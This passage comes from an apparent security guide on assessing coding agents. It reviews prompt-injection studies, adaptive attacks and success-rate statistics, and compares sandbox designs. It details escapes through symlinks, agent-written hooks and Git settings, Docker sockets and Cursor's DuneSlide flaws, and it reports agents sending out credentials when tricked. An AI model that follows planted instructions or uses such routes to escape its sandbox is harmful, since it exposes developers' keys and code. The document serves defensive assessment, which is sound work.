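Wang, Jiang and colleagues also used rules files, but with a goal closer to what a software thief might want. Their attack, PackHallu, gets the agent to replace a well-known package with the attacker's lookalike. The study covers 8 agent frameworks and 13 models, but its headline averages come from one framework, OpenHands, with five open-weight models. The agent imported the lookalike in 79.3% of cases, and in 67.7% the finished program also ran and triggered the fake package. Only the lower figure corresponds to an effect on the victim. By that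 measure, a weak model can look more secure than it is because its code often breaks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, one lookalike got into the code 70% of the time but ran only 37% of the time.

### A vendor's 85%

In 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, announced an attack called "agentjacking". The attacker sends a fake error report to Sentry, a crash-tracking service that many developers use. When a developer asks an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through a tool server and treats the attacker's text as advice on the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets and claimed an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

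The mechanism is plausible. *CARI*, by university researchers and one from Cisco, tested a similar channel and reports attack success rates of 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products blocked several attacks that stated a sensitive command explicitly, but often carried out the same action when the researchers described it in ordinary debugging language.

The 85% figure is hard to use because it was reported without the number of attempts, the agents' versions and approval settings, or a definition of success. It could be a share of targets, attempts or agent configurations, and these shares could differ widely. Tenet also has a commercial interest in a high number. The announcement gives assessors a reason to test tool replies, but not a reliable estimate of their own agents' risk.

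### Attackers who adapt

Most of the attacks described so far used text that the researchers chose before the test. Real attackers can study a defense, try an attack and revise it based on the result. Adaptive attacks copy this process, and defenses usually perform much worse against them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Each new attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, ran them, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. Depending on the defense, the candidates came from gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a language model that mutated earlier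 candidates, or people. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defenses.

Two of the defenses change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues' explanation is that designers often build a defense around known attacks, so testing it with those same attacks mostly measures how well it blocks the attacks it was built for.

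Some of these figures are probably inflated because the attackers had unrealistic help. In the tests of detectors, for example, the search could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger filing an issue can't. But the researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who had limited feedback. On a subset of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. Attackers can also rehearse on their own copy of a popular coding agent. PackHallu's search rehearsed on a stand-in agent. At its stated settings, it tries about 280 candidate texts on ten tasks each before the attacker publishes anything. The best text then got the lookalike package imported 79.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a standard hand-written attack.

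Later work mostly supports the warning. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive benchmark in which a language model improves each attack using a limited number of queries. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the improved attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same classifier in a different set-up. Some defenses that restrict what the system can do, rather than what the model reads, still gave protection in AutoDojo's tests.

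A failed adaptive attack can also mislead. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports tests with a published attack optimiser that mostly found no working attack. For most combinations of model and defense, the optimiser scored zero throughout, so it had no signal to improve on. The paper therefore states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A tester can guard against this by first showing that the attack works on an undefended agent.

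The attacker's strength matters as much as its persistence. Kurakin and colleagues used swarms of 16 agents, which shared notes, to search for successful injections in 100 invented scenarios. Against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, swarms built on three weaker Gemini models found none within 150 queries. A swarm built on Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when it had up to 320 queries.

These tasks involved general tool use rather than coding, and the researchers switched off the defenses that Google runs outside the model. With those defenses on, a similar search against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That rate is far from zero for so few queries, but the result suggests that testing a model alone can't replace testing the finished product.

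### Competitions and developers' own figures

The largest set of human attacks that includes coding agents comes from a competition run by the company Gray Swan, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 put a coding agent in a software repository and let the attacker write text such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to do the harmful thing and give no hint of it in its final message to the user.

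Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates combine coding with office tools and control of a computer screen, so they don't measure coding alone. They also depend on who took part and how they attacked the agents. Participants could experiment before submitting an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of the submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts.

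Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon contains one of the newest results from developers' own testing. According to Kurakin and colleagues' summary, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is real progress on known attacks, but the test reused old texts and again pooled several kinds of agent, so it doesn't show how a coding agent would do against somebody who writes new ones.

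Adaptation alone does not explain the difference between this 1% and the 34 scenarios out of 100 in which the swarm beat Argon. The 1% is the share of attempts that worked, while the 34 are scenarios in which at least one of up to 320 attempts worked. The swarm also pursued mostly harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse. The comparison between swarms is better evidence for the value of a strong attacker, because only the attacking model changed.

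A company that replays the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub learns how it would fare against today's casual attackers. This test is useful and takes an afternoon, but it sets only a minimum standard for resistance.

### What a number of attempts can show

To get from a rate per attempt to a risk, one has to allow for repetition. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

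$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the formula gives the earlier figure of 63%. Even at 0.5%, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 80% chance in 320. Each attempt takes little effort when it consists of filing an issue.

Now suppose a test finds no successes at all. The true rate may still be above zero, so the question is how large $p$ could be without making a clean result implausible. The usual convention is to find the $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. For 300 trials,

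$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the result supports only the claim that the attack success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When the number of trials $n$ is large, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$. After five trials with no successful attacks, the bound is about 45%. Isbarov and colleagues give 43.4% using a slightly different method, and warn against treating the zeros in their results as proof of safety.

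A tester with 300 clean trials can only just exclude an attack success rate of 1%. She can't exclude 0.9%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, she would need about 5,800 clean trials, which is feasible for an automated test but not for a consultant working by hand.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which can be false in both the test and the attack. If one wording in a hundred always works on a certain agent and the rest never do, a tester who picks a wording at random and repeats it 300 times will most likely see no successes, and will have learned only about that wording. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has the 63% chance of at least one success. AIShellJack's 314 attacks have a milder form of this problem because they share one template,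 and changing the template affected the results far more than changing the task did. Varying the attacks is more useful than repeating them, although some repetition is necessary to find texts that work only occasionally.

An attacker who learns breaks the assumption in a different way, because each failure changes what he tries next. Write $p_i$ for the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success becomes

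$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success for the first 50 attempts and 3% for the next 50, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, rather than the 63% expected if the rate stayed at 1%. A test that stopped after 50 attempts would have measured only the 1% rate and missed the increase.

Kurakin and colleagues measured this kind of learning across scenarios by attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash with an Argon swarm that began without any stored strategies. Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the swarm could not keep what it learned from one scenario to the next, and in 5% when the swarm could.

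The effect is harder to see within a single scenario. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries. If the attacker's chance of success per query had stayed constant, that figure would have dropped to 74% after 320 queries, but it dropped to 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 10%, which is what the researchers observed. A steady success rate is still poor evidence that attackers aren't learning, because they succeed in the easier scenarios first, and the difficulty of the remaining ones can hide their improvement. In the Gray Swan competition, too, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, even though participants could see what worked and reuse it.

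### What a usable report states

Readers can't check a result such as "0.6% attack success", compare it with other results or apply it to another system unless they know the test conditions. The following example shows how a tester might report a hypothetical test of the bug-fix agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact release of the agent, the model and the tool server |
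| Settings | Automatic approval on; the company's usual rules file; network access open |
| Channels | Issues and tool replies; no tests of rules files or skills |
| Attacker effort | 40 starting texts, each with 25 revisions by a named model that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning |
| Trials | 1,000, each on a fresh copy of the project |
| Success definition | A dummy key reached the tester's server |
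| Result | 6 successes, from 2 of the 40 starting texts |
| Task performance | 41 of 50 ordinary bugs fixed, and 43 of 50 with the defenses off |
| Date | The days on which the tests ran |

Interpreting the result requires the success rates per attempt and per starting text. Six of the 1,000 attempts succeeded (0.6%), but two of the 40 starting texts eventually led to a working attack (5%). Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent trials would also be misleading, because revisions of the same text resemble each other.

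Reports are vague about attacker effort more often than about any other item. They should state who or what wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had, what they could see and whether they knew about the defense. Reports should also show that the attacks work against an agent with no defenses, because if they fail against that agent too, the test has shown very little.

A report should state which claims its tests don't support, as *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does well. Its defense adds security rules to a coding agent's standing instructions, and it cut successful harmful execution from 67.4% to 43.6%. The paper states that the tests included fixed rewordings but no attacks tailored to the rules. The tests measured how often the agent refused 731 legitimate tasks on safety grounds (0.14% on average), but not whether it completed them. The benchmark doesn't separate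 requests typed by a user from text planted in a file, so the paper makes no claim about planted text, and the 43.6% figure doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

The report should include the test date because both attacks and agents keep changing. Isbarov and colleagues disclosed their attacks to the providers, who may since have fixed the workflows that failed, while each new way of configuring an agent may open another channel for injection. A stronger attacking model can also make an old result obsolete, even if the agent hasn't changed. Testers should therefore keep the attacks and the success check in a form they can rerun, at least whenever the model, the agent or its settings change.

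## What a sandbox for a coding agent must restrict

An injection may still succeed against an agent that has passed its tests, and the damage it can do then depends largely on the sandbox. Products sold as sandboxes range from a wrapper around shell commands to a separate virtual machine. An assessor can compare them by which resources each one prevents the agent from accessing.

### Seven kinds of access

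The bug-fix task involves seven kinds of access, and a gap in each permits a different harm.

| Resource | What a gap permits in the bug-fix task |
|---|---|
| File reads | The agent reads saved keys or the code of the developer's other projects |
| File writes | It changes a startup file, so an attacker's command runs when she next opens a terminal |
| Network | It sends the company's code to an attacker or gives the attacker live control of the laptop |
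| Processes and system calls | A program that the tests started interferes with her other programs or exploits a flaw in the operating system |
| Credentials | It uses the token for opening pull requests to alter a different repository |
| Privileged local services | It gets a program with more rights to open files that the agent can't open itself |
| What persists between sessions | Instructions planted during this task still influence the agent next week |

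File and network restrictions depend on one another. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that without network limits an agent can send out the keys it reads, and that without file limits it can tamper with the system to gain network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 with neither limit in place. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt whose routine setup steps included reading cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training to resist planted text was little help because the instruction came from the user, but blocking either the file reads or the connection to the outside server would have stopped the theft.

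Limits on reading still matter when the network is closed, because stolen data can leave in other ways. The bug-fix agent opens pull requests in a public repository, and a manipulated agent could put a key in the proposed code. The model provider also receives whatever files the agent reads, with or without a sandbox.

Credentials need their own restrictions because they aren't always in files. A program may inherit a token through an environment variable (a named setting it receives when it starts), which file rules don't cover. Local services are also easy to overlook. Docker, a tool that builds and runs containers, takes requests through a connection point on the same machine, and Anthropic warns that access to it effectively gives access to the whole machine. An agent could use it to take over the machine even without internet access.

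### How the kinds of isolation work

The lightest kind of isolation runs the agent's commands on the developer's own system but restricts their processes. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. The kernel blocks any request that the rules forbid. The same rules apply to every process that a restricted process starts, so a test script can't get around them by launching another program. Claude Code and Codex both use this method on laptops, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The restricted process still shares the kernel, the installed tools and the real project files with the rest of the machine.

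OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no ready-made sandboxing tool that suited a coding agent. His team's first prototype restricted network access by setting environment variables that sent common tools' traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. The current version runs commands that must stay offline under a separate Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's network access. This requires administrator rights during setup, which the team had hoped to avoid, but a program can no longer get around the block by ignoring the variables.

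A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. On Linux it relies on many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap. It normally starts with a separate set of files, whereas Claude Code and Codex leave most of the developer's files readable by default. The container still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. Programs inside the container can also access any folder, credential or connection point made available to it.

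A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, adds a layer of software between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the host's kernel, which leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit. It still relies on the host's kernel, and some programs run more slowly under it or not at all. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that claude.ai runs on Anthropic's servers.

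A virtual machine, called a microVM if it is small and starts quickly, has its own kernel. It shares the physical hardware, the hypervisor (the software that divides the hardware between machines), and any folders its owner connects to it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. Wiesen's team rejected the disposable virtual machine built into Windows, partly because Codex has to work with the developer's actual project and tools, and partly because Windows Home doesn't include it.

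Virtual machines also have practical drawbacks. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one, and a failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, which made them easier to audit but left them outside the isolation boundary. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

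Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable and that the component that failed was a network filter it wrote itself. This is one company's account of its own products, but it suggests that assessors should examine what a sandbox lets through at least as closely as the type of isolation it uses.

### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist permits only what is on it, while a denylist permits everything except what is on it. If an allowlist is missing an entry, a legitimate command fails and the developer notices, whereas a missing denylist entry goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

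Denylists can also fall out of date during a session. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can wrap the whole of Claude Code, builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar limit in Codex. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for files that match a broad deny rule before the sandbox starts, and it searches only to a set depth, so a secrets file in a deeper folder could remain readable.

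Allowlists have a different weakness, which is that a permitted address may offer more than the service the agent needs. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's attack on Cowork, which needs access to Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address, and a new filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

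The bug-fix agent would have the same problem with github.com, where the company keeps its code but an attacker can also have an account. A program may also be able to get past Claude Code's filter by claiming to contact an approved address while reaching a different server, because by default the filter checks the claimed address and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, combines a denylist with an allowlist. A company-wide denylist protects critical files, and no developer can override it. The agent can work freely inside the project folder, except on configuration files. Specific exceptions allow other necessary operations, such as reading one particular key, and the system refuses everything else unless a person approves it. The denylist is meant to guard against human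 error, not to anticipate every attack.

### NVIDIA's nine controls and two products

NVIDIA calls three controls mandatory and recommends six more. The table compares them with Claude Code's documentation as of October 2026 and Codex's as of June 2026. The Codex column draws mainly on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*.

| NVIDIA's control | Claude Code's shell sandbox, once switched on | Codex on a developer's machine |
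|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory:** allow network access only to known-good destinations | No address allowed at first; new ones normally need approval | Network off; unrestricted if the user turns it on without a filter |
| **Mandatory:** block writes outside the workspace | Yes, for shell commands | Yes, unless approved |
| **Mandatory:** block writes to agent configuration | Yes, for shell commands and most such files | Keeps its configuration folders read-only |
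| Block reads outside the workspace | Optional | Optional |
| Sandbox the editor, hooks, tool servers and skills too | Only with a boundary around the whole program | Covers file edits and the commands Codex starts |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | No, but cloud sessions use virtual machines | No; cloud tasks use containers |
| Require fresh approval for every exception | An approved address can stay open all session | Rules can approve commands in advance |
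| Keep secrets away from the agent | Optional | Optional rules against reading secret files |
| Clear out old code and secrets | Works in the developer's own folder | Works in the developer's own folder |

Both products nearly meet the mandatory controls when their sandboxes are on, and make most of the recommended ones optional. NVIDIA is stricter about configuration files. It says the agent should not be able to change them, even with the user's approval, because they can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's rule also covers plain-text rules files, but the protected paths that Anthropic and OpenAI list for a project don't include its main rules file, perhaps because developers often ask agents to update it.

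The products differ most in their defaults. Codex applies its sandbox in its default mode. Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, and on Windows it is available only through a Linux layer (WSL2). A company that has only installed Claude Code therefore can't claim that its agents are sandboxed.

When enabled, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access. In the bug-fix task, the sandbox would cover the test run but not the local server that supplies error reports. Anthropic says the shell sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended work and recommends isolating the whole program.

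Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and the permission mode determines whether a person, a classifier or nobody reviews the request. If the developer has already approved commands of that kind, the retry runs without a prompt, though she may have assumed when she approved them that they would stay in the sandbox. An administrator can turn these retries off.

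Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing and the sandbox can't start. A separate setting makes the program exit instead, and an administrator can enforce this setting for every developer. On Linux, Codex shows a warning at startup if the bubblewrap program is missing or its substitute can't create the isolation it needs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* doesn't specify whether commands then fail or run unprotected, so an assessor would have to test this on a machine without the component.

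### Approval and other controls that resemble isolation

An approval prompt lets a user decide whether an action starts, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it is running. A company that has only set up approval prompts might still call its agents sandboxed. In Codex, a user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. The two are less separate in Claude Code, where the mode for skipping prompts also lets sandboxed commands contact addresses outside the allowed list, unless somebody has locked that list.

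Permission prompts only work if users pay attention to them, and attention tends to fade. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless. Anthropic reports that adding the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, people might read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic gives no measurement of this.

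A command allowlist specifies the commands an agent may run without asking. It usually checks the text of the command and can't control what the resulting program does. NVIDIA considers such lists largely redundant when the operating system enforces a boundary, but still useful if somebody misconfigures that boundary.

Trusted-folder settings prompt the developer to say whether she trusts a project when she first opens it. Her answer is a judgement about the project and doesn't restrict the agent. An attacker's code can also run before the prompt appears, and Anthropic received three reports of such attacks on Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran a hook that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before processing the project's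 configuration.

Branch protection is a rule on the code-hosting service that can block a change to the main version until another person reviews it. The service enforces it outside the agent, so the rule still applies if the agent is manipulated. For a similar bug-fix task, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends letting the agent propose a change but not merge it. Branch protection doesn't protect the developer's laptop, where an agent that can't merge code may still be able to read her keys.

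### GhostApproval

Approval also fails if the prompt contains false information. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, tested six coding tools with a repository containing a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file. The link looked like an ordinary settings file in the project but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. Planted documentation contained instructions for the agent to edit the apparent settings file. All six tools were vulnerable in some form, and the possible consequences included an attacker gaining remote access to the machine.

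Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked for approval but showed the link's harmless name instead of the file that would change. Claude Code's model had identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt left it out. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo or reject the edit. Augment made the change without asking at all.

The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix by the time Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, the attacks it commits to defending against, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

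Wiz's view that consent requires accurate information is more convincing, though Anthropic has a point that a person who trusts a malicious project has already accepted some risk. The second prompt exists so that she can judge one particular edit, which she can't do if it names the wrong file. Current versions of Claude Code warn about such links.

It is unclear when that warning was added. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company explains the discrepancy. This is a reason for assessors to test the installed version rather than rely on a vendor's release notes.

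Turning on Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have prevented the problem, because the file-editing tool runs outside it. A sandbox around the whole program could have blocked the write regardless of what the prompt displayed, provided it checked the file's real location. Anthropic makes the same point about Cowork, where the software must follow a link to its destination before deciding whether to allow access.

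### The openings that useful work requires

The safest sandbox would have no network, no credentials and no connection to other programs, but the bug-fix agent could do little in it. The agent may need to download a package, start a test database and open a pull request. If the sandbox blocks these steps, developers are likely to turn it off. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

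Packages are the easiest need to meet. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs them during a setup phase, with access to the network and any configured secrets. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects against an attacker who later manipulates the agent, but a malicious package's installation script could still use both the network and the secrets during setup. The arrangement is also inconvenient if the agent needs another package partway through its work.

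OpenAI uses a less strict arrangement for work on its own computers. Its network policy lets Codex contact expected addresses, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Services that tests depend on are harder to sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, and most database programs can't connect through its network filter. Anthropic suggests running commands that need Docker or a database outside the sandbox, where they have the developer's full access. It warns that if such a command reads a file in the project, Claude can edit that file and then run the command. A virtual machine that contains the agent, the tests and a separate copy of Docker takes more setup, but it avoids giving the agent access to the developer's copy.

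An agent can use a credential without seeing it. Claude Code can optionally give commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and its network filter substitutes the token only in requests to chosen addresses. This prevents a manipulated agent from copying the token and sending it to an attacker. The agent can still misuse the token at those addresses, for example to delete a branch, so the token should allow no more than the task requires. OpenAI's guidance for enterprises similarly recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task.

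Each of these openings needs a justification that an assessor can check, and should usually be as narrow as the work allows. For example, if the task requires proposing changes to one repository, "the agent needs GitHub" doesn't justify access to every repository the developer can change.

A coding agent can't fix bugs without write access to the project, so the sandbox has to allow it. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the risk of manipulated output to the user, but other programs may run the edited files before the user has read them.

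## How programs outside the sandbox can undo it

A sandbox around the bug-fix agent limits what the agent's own commands can reach, but it doesn't limit the developer's editor, the company's build system or any other downstream component that later runs a file the agent wrote. Even if the agent on every company laptop is sandboxed, meaning its own processes can't cross an enforced boundary, the company may still not have a sandboxed pipeline. That stricter condition requires that nothing the agent writes can cause harm beyond the boundary unless it first passes a check.

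The best evidence for the difference comes from *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published by Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for developers' machines. It describes seven ways to cross the sandbox boundary in Cursor, Google's Antigravity, and the command-line agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so it didn't need to break the sandbox itself.

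### Seven findings in four products

Pillar sorts the findings into four classes.

| Class | Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete denylist | Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed whatever its rules didn't forbid, including ways to start programs outside it | Google called the report valid but hard to exploit |
| Project configuration treated as trusted | Antigravity | The editor ran a task from a settings file the agent could write | Google gave the same answer |
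| Project configuration treated as trusted | Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from a file the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Project configuration treated as trusted | Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python program the agent could replace | Fixed |
| Project configuration treated as trusted | Cursor | An editor extension acted on Git settings the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
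| Command judged safe by name alone | Codex CLI | A Git command on the "safe" list could also write files | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Reachable privileged service | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | The agent could ask Docker to do what the sandbox forbade | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a vulnerability |

Four of the seven findings involve project configuration. Editors have long gotten build, test and launch instructions from files in the project folder, on the assumption that a person wrote them. When a developer opened a project in Cursor, for example, an extension looked for copies of Python in the folder and ran each one to check its version. The extension ran outside the sandbox, but the agent inside the sandbox could replace the Python program. The replacement could still report the correct version, so the developer would notice nothing.

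Blocking the agent from writing to folders with the usual names for Python installations would not work, because the extension recognises an installation by its contents. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, confirmed this with two folders whose names had nothing to do with Python. Cursor's protection for Git had the same weakness. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the sandbox blocked writes to Git's settings file only at its usual location, although Git allows the file to be elsewhere. In version 2.5, Cursor had already fixed one escape through Git settings, which Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service, lists with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

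Cursor's problem with hooks arose because, for compatibility, it also read hook files in the format of its competitor Claude Code. It could run the commands in those files without dedicated approval from the user, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) argues that vendors should ask not only whether the agent may write a file, but also whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust the file enough to execute it.

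Planted code can also run long after the agent has finished. In Antigravity, the planted task did nothing until the developer restarted the editor and reopened the project, so a record of the agent's session would show an ordinary file edit and no attack. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) concludes that no list of permitted or forbidden files can fully prevent this, and that editors should stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote. He is right that a list isn't enough, since a coding agent has to write files that somebody will run. But refusing writes to known settings files still blocks the easiest attacks, and a company can do that without waiting for the editor's maker to change the editor.

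The problem extends beyond these four products. In September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight ways to make coding agents run code through a project's Git settings. grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, reports that the methods covered seven agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and that four had no patch at publication.

Codex kept a list of Git commands that supposedly only display information, and it ran them without approval and outside the sandbox. One of these commands had an option to write its output to a file. An attacker could use that option to change the project's Git settings so that the attacker's program would run when the developer next used Git to review changes. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects a Git command's arguments and settings, and asks for approval unless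 the command is read-only. An attack can still get past this kind of inspection. Help Net Security describes a Cursor flaw in which the attacker altered the environment around an approved command so that the command did something else.

The bug-bounty reviewers who first handled the Codex report couldn't reproduce the attack, because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel (2026) replied in *GitPwned* that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else would then stop the attack. OpenAI later confirmed the flaw, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. A sandbox test should assume, as Fogel does, that the model will comply. In the earlier formula for expected loss, this means setting $p_{\text{act}}$ to 1 and measuring only the damage $L$.

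The same reasoning applies to Pillar's findings. In several demonstrations, Pillar gave the agent its instructions directly because that is easiest to reproduce. These demonstrations show what happens once a model complies, but not how often a model would comply if the same instructions were in a planted document.

### Three answers to one Docker report

The Docker finding shows how much vendors can differ over one problem. Unlike Antigravity, the three affected products used allowlists on macOS, but the allowlists covered only the agent's processes. An agent that could contact Docker could use it to open the user's home folder, including keys and browser data. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes another sandboxing tool that used to allow access to Docker by default and now blocks it unless the user opts in and sees a warning.

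Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors and describes their responses in *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026). Cursor agreed that the flaw was serious and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the behavior depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI also said its current permissions model blocks this kind of connection unless the user explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

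The attack works only if the user has installed Docker Desktop and given the agent network access. For Cursor, NVD lists another developer tool as a requirement. Many developers will meet these conditions, since a project whose tests need a database often needs Docker too. Pillar's summary table marks the Docker finding as fixed, but Lisichkin's account reports a fix only for Cursor. A company that relied on the table could wrongly conclude that its Gemini CLI users were safe.

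Google's answer on Antigravity was similar to the Gemini CLI team's. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites a report that Google left both Antigravity findings unpatched. However, according to CyberScoop, Pillar reported a different Antigravity flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty.

### DuneSlide: a fault in the sandbox itself

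Some escapes don't depend on a downstream component. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs found in Cursor's own enforcement. In the first, the sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder in which the command runs, but the agent could choose a folder outside the project. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), the public record of this flaw, a manipulated agent could make a sensitive folder writable and overwrite the program that applied the sandbox. The second flaw was in how Cursor worked out where a link between files led.

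Both flaws received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports that Cursor fixed them in version 3.0, released on 2 April, three months before Cato published. Codex had an earlier flaw much like the first one. Fogel explains that Codex also used a folder the model chose to decide where the model could write.

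A tester can find a flaw like DuneSlide by testing the sandbox alone, for example by having the agent try every way the tester can think of to write outside the project. This test would miss Cursor's Python flaw, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to. To find that flaw, the tester has to watch what the editor, which runs outside the sandbox, does with the file the agent wrote. The fix may also have to come from another company. Cursor's maker could correct its own handling of folders, but many editor extensions come from other companies, which wrote them before agents could edit their input.

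### From an issue title to release credentials

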